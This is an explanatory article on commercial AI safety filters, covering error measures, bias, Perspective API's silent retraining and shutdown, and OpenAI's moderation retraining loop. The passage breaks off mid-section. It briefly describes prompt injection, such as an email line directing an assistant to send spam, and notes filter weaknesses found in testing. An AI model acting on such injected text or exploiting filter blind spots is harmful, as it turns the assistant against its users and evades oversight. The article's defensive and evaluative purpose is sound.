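# Commercial AI safety filters: how vendors retrain them, where they are biased, and how customers can test their accuracy

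## How a safety filter decides and how its errors are counted

A safety filter is a classifier that screens text or images going into or out of an online service. Companies that run chatbots, AI agents and online communities can buy or rent one from vendors such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One kind, a moderation classifier, flags harmful content such as hate, threats or sexual material. Another, an injection detector, flags text written to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions instead of its owner's, such as a line in an email that tells an AI assistant to send spam from the reader's account.

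Filters can err by flagging legitimate content (over-moderation) or by letting harmful content through (under-moderation). Vendors replace the model behind a filter from time to time, which can change both kinds of error for every customer at once. Customers therefore have to measure more than once how accurate a filter is and for whom, and the usual measures are easy to misread.

### Where the filter sits and what it returns

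The simplest setup puts the filter in front of the AI model, so the service forwards a user's message only if the filter does not flag it. A second check can screen the model's answer before the user sees it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the guide to Google's filtering service, advises customers to configure the two checks separately, because attacks arrive in prompts, while answers may leak private data or contain harmful text.

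Agents need more checks because they also call tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, and the text a tool returns may contain an injection. Microsoft's Foundry service can scan at four points: the user's input, the call the agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. An agent's settings fully override those of its underlying model, so a customer who configures only input and output scanning for the agent leaves tool calls and responses unscanned. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points, including one just before and one just after each tool call.

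A customer's software sends text or images to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online service whose output is typical of safety filters. It returns an overall true-or-false flag, plus a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. Whether that frame is a problem depends on the customer's service, and OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals for the customer's policy instead of as automatic decisions to block.

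The filter flags any item that scores above a set threshold. A children's site might set the violence threshold at 0.5 and flag the frame from the war film, while a film archive might set it at 0.95 and let the frame through. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that scores risk from 0 to 100, and suggests thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. An item that scores 50 is a violation on a strict or moderate service but acceptable on a loose one. If the customer has some labelled examples, the method instead tries every threshold on them and keeps the one with the best result.

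Model Armor uses three confidence levels instead of a numerical threshold. Their names can mislead because "High" flags the least, catching only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything with a slight sign of a violation. Customers also choose what happens after a flag. Google recommends starting in "inspect only" mode, which logs the detection and lets the message through.

### Trained classifiers and models that take a written policy

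Safety filters acquire their rules in different ways. In the traditional method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy and train a classifier on them. The classifier never receives the policy's text, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and changing the policy requires retraining.

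The alternative is a language model that takes two inputs, a written policy and the item to classify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way and outputs a verdict and its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, run the model, and edit the wording if the verdicts are wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of teen-safety policies as prompts for this model, adding new filter behaviour through text alone (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

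OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a classifier with 395 million parameters is about a hundred times faster than a filter that writes out its reasoning first. The classifier is also cheaper to retrain when policies change, according to the paper, because developers of a reasoning filter must regenerate its whole set of worked explanations each time. This retraining objection applies to reasoning filters with the policy trained in. *LPG* (2026) describes "policy-aware" filters that take the rules at the time of use and need no retraining, though they must process a possibly long document for each verdict.

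OpenAI combines the two approaches internally. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers flag anything that might be relevant, and a larger reasoning model reviews what they flagged. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

"Updating" a filter can therefore mean any of three changes, with different consequences for its errors:

| What changes | What happens to the scores or verdicts | What happens to the errors |
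|---|---|---|
| Model weights (retraining) | Any item's score can change | Misses and false alarms can each go up or down |
| Threshold | Scores stay the same | Fewer misses come with more false alarms, and the reverse |
| Policy text | Any item's verdict can change | Both can move, and so can the definition of an error |

Changing a policy's wording complicates testing, because an item that was harmless under the old wording may be harmful under the new one, which makes its old test label wrong. New weights can be hard to notice, because customers who call a filter by an alias (a name such as "latest", whose underlying model can change) receive them without changing anything themselves. Customers who call a pinned version keep the same model.

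### Counting the errors

Every item is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or passes it. The standard measures all come from counting those four combinations:

- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. Some papers call it the detection rate or true-positive rate.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the filter flags.
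- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.

The base rate depends only on the traffic, but the other three also depend on the threshold, so a recall figure means little without the FPR measured at the same threshold. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared injection detectors with each threshold set to give an FPR of 0.1%. Their own detector caught 65.3% of the attacks, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

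Take a service with 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 0.5% are harmful, and a filter with 95% recall and a 1% FPR.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,750 out of 14,700, or about 32%. About two-thirds of flags are on harmless messages, even though the filter wrongly flags only one harmless message in a hundred, because there are 199 times as many harmless messages as harmful ones.

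Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter gets right, hides this. It comes to 98.98% here, so a vendor could truthfully advertise "99% accurate", but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.5%. Google makes the same point with a 1% base rate in its teaching material on these measures, and advises against using accuracy when one class is rare. "Accuracy" can also mean different things. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3% for the larger model, but the test applies several policies to each item and counts a success only if the model is right on all of them.

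The general formula, with π for the base rate, is:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

With recall and FPR fixed as above, precision is 99% on a test set that is half harmful and 32% at a base rate of 0.5%. Real base rates can be far lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the example filter's precision would be about 4.5% and 0.9%. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Lowering the FPR also raises precision. At an FPR of 0.1%, precision at the 0.5% base rate rises to 83%. For this reason, Jacob and colleagues argue for very low FPRs in injection detectors, especially where a model provider screens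 all its traffic, because ordinary chatbot conversations almost never contain injections.

The formula assumes that recall and FPR are the same on real traffic as on the test set, but they may differ. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers that look for flaws in software automation scripts, tested this assumption on older scripts with a base rate of 31.5%. Precision was 71.7%, compared with the 77.9% predicted from the benchmark figures, and the FPR was 14.86% instead of 9.47%.

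Two summary numbers often appear in published tests, and both depend on the share of harmful items in the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the example filter, it is 0.97 on a half-harmful test set and 0.48 on the million messages, although the filter is the same. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that a filter that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 on balanced data and 0.09 with ten harmless items for each harmful one. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore barely better than guessing on the balanced data but a strong result on the imbalanced data, so comparisons only make sense within the same test set.

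### Whether a score is a probability

A filter's score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of items scored 0.7 are violations. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

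*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured an error of 4.3% for a filter trained only on labels, and rescaling its scores with a single number cut the error to 1.5%. The reasoning filter in the same study put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost nothing to adjust. When the researchers required a false positive rate of 1%, that filter kept only about a tenth of its recall. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem in language models accessed through a vendor's interface, whose scores took only 10 or 11 distinct values.

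Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the messages are violations, and a customer runs it on traffic where 0.5% are. If the violations and the harmless messages each otherwise resemble those in the test set, only about 1% of the messages scored 0.7 will be violations.

### Why vendors retrain, and what that does to the errors

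Safety filters need updating because language changes, so a classifier trained on last year's insults misses new ones, and because attackers find wordings that get through. Customers also complain, and Google and Microsoft both direct them to their support desks to report false positives. According to *LPG*, policies change faster than any retraining cycle. OpenAI says it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns that customers' own rules based on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time".

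Retraining for any of these reasons affects more than the items that prompted it, because the new weights produce a new score for everything. Suppose gamers complain that the filter flags "I'll kill you next round", and the vendor adds hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble harmful ones) to the training data. Scores for playful threats fall and the FPR improves, but some real threats in similar words may now score below the threshold too. Training a filter to recognize new slang carries the opposite risk, since innocent uses of the same words may score higher. Good retraining can also improve both rates. Customers cannot tell from the reason for an update which of these has happened.

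A filter's scores can shift a lot when it is retrained. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same injection detector repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. This was a research model, and vendors may take care to keep scores steady between versions, but a threshold tuned on one version is not guaranteed to work the same way on the next.

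Suppose an update takes the example filter from 95% to 96% recall and from 1% to 1.5% FPR. It catches 50 more harmful messages a month and flags 4,975 more harmless ones. Precision drops from 32% to 24%, while accuracy slips by half a point. Whether the customer should welcome this depends on the relative cost of the two errors, which *Safety-Flag* (2026) builds into a single formula:

cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − recall)

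Here λ is the number of false alarms that do as much damage as one miss. The update reduces total damage only if λ is above roughly 100, which is plausible for credible threats of violence but hard to defend for swearing. *Safety-Flag* found that, among the moderation models it tested, the one whose errors did the least damage depended on both π and λ, so two customers can reasonably disagree about the same update.

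### What counts as bias

Bias, in the sense used from here on, is a difference in error rates between groups or languages. A filter is biased against a group if it flags harmless messages by or about that group more often than other harmless messages, or if it misses more of the abuse aimed at them. A difference in flag rates, the share of all messages flagged, is something else. Three invented languages on one service show why:

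| | Base rate | Recall | FPR | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 2% | 95% | 1% | 2.9% | 66% |
| Language B | 0.5% | 95% | 1% | 1.5% | 32% |
| Language C | 0.5% | 95% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 17% |

The filter flags messages in A about twice as often as messages in B, but it is not biased between them because its error rates are the same for both. Between A and C there is bias even though the filter flags them equally often, because a harmless message in C is 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as one in A. Precision can't replace error rates as a test for bias either, since it differs between A and B only because their base rates differ.

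Flag rates are easy to compute from a log, but error rates require someone to judge which messages were really harmful. That judgement can be biased. If labellers mistake harmless messages in a dialect for abuse, the filter's false positives on those messages are counted as correct flags.

The rates of missed attacks and false alarms both need checking for each group, because one can vary between groups while the other does not. Shire and Kim found this pattern when they compared subject areas. One of their detectors caught only 43.5% of the attacks in text about code but nearly all of them in other subjects. Another wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal text, though it did not miss more attacks in that subject.

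## Perspective API, retrained without notice and closing at the end of 2026

Perspective API is a moderation classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, has always offered it free, and will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Researchers used it as heavily as websites did, so its faults are unusually well documented, including how Jigsaw's retraining affected other people's results.

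Perspective API gives each comment a customer submits a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Separate scores cover attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Each site decides how to use the scores. Comment software from the Coral Project, for example, rejects any comment with a toxicity score above 0.8 unless the site's owner changes the setting.

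Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later put the figure at almost two billion, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages, and credited Perspective with letting the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used Perspective to check the output of their language models and to remove harmful text from training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), an interview with Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman.

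### How a training set made "gay" look toxic

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported Perspective's best-known fault, which was that Jigsaw's first classifiers gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

The cause was the training set, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in the matching test set were toxic, which implies that roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual" and 6% for "heterosexual". A classifier trained on such data makes fewer errors if it treats the word as a sign of toxicity, and the data contain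 too few harmless uses for it to learn to tell an insult from a self-description. This can happen even if the raters labelled every comment correctly.

Jigsaw's team looked for this imbalance in 51 identity terms. For each of the worst affected terms, they added harmless passages containing it until the share of toxic comments among those using the term matched the share in the whole data set. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. The team took the passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless, which a check of 1,000 passages confirmed for 99.5%. They added 4,620 passages in total, equal to less than 4% of the original training set.

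To test the correction, the researchers trained the original model, the corrected model and a control ten times each. They added 4,620 random Wikipedia passages to the control's training data to check whether extra text of any kind helped. They tested the models on 77,000 sentences built from templates such as "I am a [term]" and "I hate all [term]", half of them toxic. For each identity term, they took the gap between the FPR on its sentences and the overall FPR, then added up the gaps. Compared with the original model, the total was 29% lower for the corrected model and 5% higher for the control. The corrected model's total for missed toxic sentences, calculated the same way, was also 16% lower, so reducing one bias did not increase the other.

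More than two-thirds of the gap in false positives remained, though. The experiment also used research models and artificial sentences, so it does not establish how much the live service improved. It does show that a single quality figure is a poor way to detect bias. On ordinary comments, the probability that a toxic comment outscored a harmless one was 0.960 before the correction and 0.959 after it, so a customer who tracked only that number would not have noticed the bias or its correction.

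Jigsaw itself published the failure and then ran a public competition on it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls this rare among commercial providers. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) added further measures of bias and a large test set of real comments labeled with the identities they mention. Later audits, including one of five commercial services, still found that Perspective's errors fell unevenly on different groups.

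### The same texts, scored twice

Correcting bias is one good reason to retrain a filter. Hartmann and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of Jigsaw, accept that new slurs and coded language also warranted updates. Google let customers submit corrections to scores they thought were wrong, and these corrections supplied some of the material for retraining.

Jigsaw's Conversation AI project page offered a mailing list for announcements of new and retired models, but Jigsaw told subscribers that it could not notify them of every update and that scores might change unannounced. Some of Perspective's updates were therefore silent, meaning that the vendor changed a deployed filter without telling customers. Customers also could not call an earlier version.

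In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored sentences from the web with Perspective, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and split each one into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation. A text counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

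| | Scored before September 2020 | Scored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% on these figures, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. All of Perspective's other scores changed too, and the threat scores shifted about twice as much as the toxicity scores.

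Part of this fall comes from how the collection was made. Its creators chose sentences by their old scores, and because most text on the web is harmless, the top quarter held many sentences that the old model had scored too high. Any new model with different weaknesses would score those sentences lower, even if it were no more accurate overall. Scores on ordinary comments may have moved less.

The shift also appeared in text that nobody had selected by score. Researchers commonly measure a language model's "expected maximum toxicity" by having it write 25 continuations of each prompt, taking the highest toxicity score for each prompt and averaging these maximums over all prompts. For OpenAI's GPT-3 on toxic prompts, this average fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when the same text was rescored, according to a summary of the study by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

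Such a shift distorts any comparison between an old score and a new one. HELM, a public ranking of language models that began in November 2022, scored each model's output around the time the model joined, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its toxic share stayed at 10.1%. Many models had nearly equal shares, so small changes reordered them. The least toxic models kept their lead. Most of them were made by Cohere, whose research lab ran the study.

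The fastest change concerned UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic. Its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% when the researchers rescored the same text, only a couple of months after a conference had accepted the paper. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. UDDIA's developers had compared it with older techniques using scores copied from a 2021 paper. When the researchers rescored every technique, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in the published comparison.

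Rescoring only some of the data can also mislead. Researchers often rescored a model's continuations but kept the old labels for the prompts, so the "toxic" group still contained thousands of prompts that the newer version of Perspective rated harmless. Harmless prompts tend to produce harmless continuations, so the models looked safer than they did when the same version scored both prompts and continuations.

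A website owner can make the same mistake with the site's own logs. If the share of comments scoring above 0.8 halves from one year to the next, the owner may credit a new code of conduct when only the filter changed.

### Whether the new scores were better

Thousands of prompts crossed the threshold in the rescoring study, but nobody labelled the texts again, so the study doesn't show how many were on the wrong side before or afterwards.

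Judging by the prompts whose scores moved most, many of the changes were corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01, "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02, and the start of a sentence about arthropods from 0.84 to 0.11. The old model had apparently scored unfamiliar words as abuse. A prompt containing an obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. Other changes are harder to judge. A complaint about shovelling large amounts of dog mess in the heat went from 0.29 to 0.80 because of one swear word, though it insulted nobody. A children's site might welcome that change, while a forum for adults might count it as a new false alarm.

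These examples come from a list of the 20 most extreme changes, which may not resemble the other 10,000 or so. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common among the prompts that moved from toxic to non-toxic. Jigsaw may have reduced its bias against identity terms, as Dixon and colleagues had set out to do, but the same pattern would appear if the new model had started to miss racist remarks. Human labels for a random sample of 400 changed prompts would have been enough to estimate the share of real corrections to within about five percentage points.

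If retraining lowers all scores without changing their order, a customer can restore the old decisions by lowering the threshold. No new threshold can do that if retraining changes which texts score higher than others, as it did when the football club and the obscenity swapped places. The study used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and does not separate these two effects for the collection as a whole.

Two sets of scores also aren't enough to determine how many updates took place between them, or when. Pozzobon and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Jigsaw described a new generation of the model that reads text character by character. This could explain the higher scores for swear words inside longer words, which a model that reads whole words can miss. It probably doesn't explain every change, since some of HELM's scores had changed by April 2023, within about six months of HELM's launch.

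The researchers asked Jigsaw to number its models and announce updates consistently. They advised authors to publish the date of every score, and benchmark maintainers to keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts to score again each time they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the maintainers have to rescore everything.

### What Perspective's users could not find out

Three years later, Perspective still had neither pinned versions nor a changelog, although many studies depended on it. Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or examined it. In 83, researchers tested Perspective against other classifiers or labelled data. In 61 they used it to evaluate language models, in 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and in 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques of the tool. In the 140 papers where researchers used Perspective for evaluation,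 measurement or filtering, its mistakes could affect the findings.

Errors compound when developers use the same tool to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags harmless posts in African American English. If developers drop the flagged posts, the model is trained on less of the dialect and rarely writes it. When they then use Perspective to grade the model, it scores better because its output contains less of the dialect that Perspective wrongly flags.

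The review also found gaps in what Jigsaw told its users about the scores. According to technical documentation from 2017 that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set in which half the comments were toxic, which is true of hardly any real discussion. Toxic comments are much rarer on Wikipedia's discussion pages, so a comment scored 0.7 there would have only about a 20% chance of being toxic, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated on the balanced set.

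Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, about the length of a short paragraph. Jigsaw's published documentation doesn't mention this limit, and the review cites a 2023 study of a cybercrime forum for it. A long comment that begins politely and ends with a threat could therefore get a low score, and a customer who tested the filter on long texts would have measured its accuracy only on their openings.

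The raters' instructions also differed from the public definition of toxicity. Under the definition, a comment must be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters call it toxic for either reason. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. Outsiders could measure differences in how Perspective treated some dialects and languages, with German and Hindi among the best-known cases, but they could not trace those differences to the raters, the instructions or the choice of texts.

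Some of Perspective's poor results are due more to how people used it than to the tool itself. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgements of political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. Jigsaw had not built Perspective to detect political incivility, and its definition of toxicity does not quite match that concept. In tests of hate-speech detection on real-world posts, Perspective performed badly but still beat the academic models.

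Hartmann and colleagues, who criticize Perspective themselves, caution that its long list of known faults is not evidence that it was worse than filters nobody can inspect. Jigsaw published training data, its own bias evaluations, advice on thresholds and model cards (short documents on how a model works and where it fails), so critics had far more to examine than they have for closed rivals.

### The closure and the search for a successor

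Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities, which have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and to Jigsaw's shift to other challenges. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and for higher usage limits until February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration but points to other tools that Perspective inspired. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software with a Perspective plugin, have advised users to migrate.

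After the closure, nobody will be able to score texts with Perspective, so disputed results can't be checked by running the texts again. To limit this problem, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public data sets through the service between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They released 5,897,618 sets of scores, covering 95.7% of the texts they sent. Most failures were in languages that Perspective does not support. The archive holds scores and identifiers but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original data sets. Perspective provides no version number, so each record includes the time of its query instead. If Jigsaw retrained the model during those three months, the archive contains scores from more than one version, and the timestamps are the only way to look for when the change happened.

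A site moving to another filter can run the new one on the same public texts and compare the scores. This will show where the two filters disagree, but the site will need labelled examples of its own traffic to set a new threshold.

For a longer-term replacement, the review sets out ten requirements, each of which responds to a failure of Perspective:

| Requirement | What the maintainers of a successor should do |
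|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind every result, and give each release a version that users can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Context | Accept information about who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far human raters agree |
| Languages | Test and report each supported language separately |
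| Independence | Keep the tool open source, free of any single vendor and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model weights, training data and labelling instructions to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the communities it affects, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Submit to continuous independent audits, and publish the findings and the fixes |
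| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single backer can end the service by leaving |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages. Filters that take a written policy let users choose their own definition, but users rarely track versions of their policies any more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

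Some of the requirements conflict with one another. A filter that takes context into account has to process more personal data about speakers and their targets, and publishing details about raters exposes them too. The paper proposes no budget and acknowledges that no durable funding model exists for a tool that must be revalidated whenever language changes.

Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to fund a successor to Perspective or hand the tool over to another organization, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons. At the least, they ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions for each language and its instructions to raters. The closing notice mentions no such plans.

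## OpenAI's moderation endpoint and its retraining loop

Sites leaving Perspective can move to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which is also free. Its models have version names, which Perspective's lacked. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI retrains its moderation models. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026) outlines the same retraining loop for the current model and refers developers to the 2022 paper for the rest. Some details may have changed between the two documents.

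### One round of the loop

OpenAI begins with a large random sample of the text that passes through its services, taken only from customers who have consented. A customer who opts out therefore keeps its own kind of content out of the training data. OpenAI masks personal information in the sample and scores every item with its latest moderation model.

People can label only a small part of this sample. OpenAI picks that part by active learning, which means that the current model's scores help decide what people label next. It combines three kinds of items:

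- items picked at random, so that some of the training data still resembles ordinary traffic
- items that score above a threshold in some category, because these are likely violations
- items that score closest to 0.5, where the model is least able to tell harmful text from harmless text

OpenAI then groups the selected items by their metadata and weights each group by the square root of its size. A group with 100 times as many items as another counts only 10 times as much, which keeps the training data varied.

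Annotators hired through outside vendors label the items. In regular sessions, OpenAI reviews borderline cases and cases where the annotators and its own auditors disagreed, and makes the instructions more specific. To assess the annotators, the auditors recheck 10 items in each category that annotators labelled as violations and 10 that the model scored above 0.5, then compute an F1 score. They don't use the rate of agreement between auditors and annotators because, like accuracy, it is misleading when violations are rare. The first 10 items can reveal false alarms and the other 10 can reveal misses, but neither group will include a violation that both the annotator and the model missed.

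Wrong labels still get through, so OpenAI periodically splits the training set in half, trains a model on each half and uses that model to score the other half. OpenAI then flags every item whose score disagrees with its label. Auditors check a random portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30% are mislabeled, annotators relabel all the flagged items.

OpenAI used its language model GPT-3 to write examples of rare harms. In one prompt, the researchers asked for a forum post about a teenager's self-harm, told by a friend, that contained the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". Filling in such details at random made the examples more varied. Human labelling mattered here too. When the researchers generated twice as much text as their labelled training set contained, and took each label from the prompt instead of from a person, the resulting classifier performed worse.

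OpenAI then retrains the classifier, which in 2022 was a small GPT model with a separate output for each of eight categories. Early on, nearly all its labelled text came from public data sets, which differ from customers' production traffic. The researchers therefore added a penalty that grew when the model's internal representations of public and production text differed on average. When the labels came only from public data, the penalty raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Once 60,000 labelled production items and some synthetic text had been added to the training set, the penalty raised it only from 0.621 to 0.632 and lowered the AUPRC for hate from 0.843 to 0.818.

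Before a release, OpenAI's researchers check which words the scores depend on. They delete words from each training example as long as its score stays above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the shortened examples were in fact unsafe. The other 3% exposed faults, such as a full stop that contributed to the score. Staff also try to fool each new version by hand. They found that a "#" raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets from academic data sets. OpenAI writes new training examples to correct such faults, then repeats the process.

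### Why active learning finds rare harms faster

In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hate with threats. Annotators would have to read about 590,000 random prompts to find 100 examples of hate with threats.

Markov and colleagues compared random selection with active learning. They trained a first model on 6,000 public examples, had it score 500,000 production items, selected about 2,000 of those for labelling, added them to the training set and trained again. They did this three times with each method.

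| Category | Share of randomly selected items | Share of items selected by active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Any category | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

Active learning helps because a model can score every item at a much lower cost than human review, leaving people to label only a small selection. At a base rate of 0.03%, 500,000 items contain about 150 threats against a group, but a random sample of 2,000 will usually contain one or none. Even an inaccurate model can improve on this if it scores threats higher than most other text, because they will then be overrepresented among the items with high or middling scores. Over three rounds of 2,000 labels each, random selection would yield about two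 of these threats and active learning about 40. Models trained on the data chosen by active learning also improved more in every category.

Active learning is much weaker at finding violations that the current model misses entirely. If a new insult scores 0.01, it won't be selected as a likely violation or an uncertain item, so only the random part of the selection can pick it up. If the insult occurs in one message in 10,000 and annotators label 500 random messages a round, they would see it about once every 20 rounds. Red-teaming and customer complaints may reveal it sooner.

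### Why the selected items mislead as a test set

Using the labelled items as a test set would give badly wrong error rates. The filter in the earlier example, with 95% recall and a 1% FPR, flags 14,700 of a million messages and passes 985,300. If annotators label 1,000 messages from each group, about 323 of the flagged ones will be harmful and 677 harmless. The 1,000 passed ones will probably all be harmless, because only 250 of the 985,300 are harmful. Calculating directly from these labels would then give a recall of 100% and an FPR of 40% (677 out of 1,677).

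Weighting each labelled message by the number of messages it represents, 14.7 for a flagged one and 985.3 for a passed one, gives the correct FPR of 1%. Estimated recall is still 100% because the sample contained no missed messages. If it had contained one, that message would have counted as 985 and lowered the estimate to 83%. A usable estimate of recall therefore needs many more labels on passed messages, the labels that active learning avoids collecting.

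Weighting also works only if every message had some chance of selection, so it can't correct a set made up solely of messages with scores closest to 0.5. OpenAI's random selections give every message that chance. On their own, they form a fair test set, though one with very few violations.

Such data also distort comparisons between two versions of a model, as did the sentences picked by their old Perspective scores. The old model is bound to do badly on items it scored near 0.5, so almost any replacement will look like an improvement.

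### Template sentences against identity bias

Earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier flagged the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The likely cause is that the names of some groups appeared disproportionately often in hateful training examples, a problem Dixon and colleagues had found at Jigsaw five years earlier. In OpenAI's training data, for example, 17 of the 21 items containing "all immigrants" were hateful, so a model trained on them could flag the phrase even when nothing around it was hateful.

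The researchers responded with templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and "[subject] is foolish". They labelled the sentence hateful when the subject was a demographic group, such as "Latino", and safe when it was an object, such as "black blanket". Because the rest of the sentence is the same, a model can't get the labels right by reacting to "selfish" or "black" alone. The researchers wanted it to learn that hate requires both a group and a negative description.

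Judging by the examples in the paper, though, these pairs include no harmless sentences about a group. Dixon and colleagues had added such text, but OpenAI's model had to learn from the rest of its training data that "black women" is harmless by itself.

The 69,000 synthetic examples raised the AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, a figure that OpenAI still cites in its 2026 document and attributes to an earlier version of the model. The full experiment tested three training sets on production traffic, with three training runs for each:

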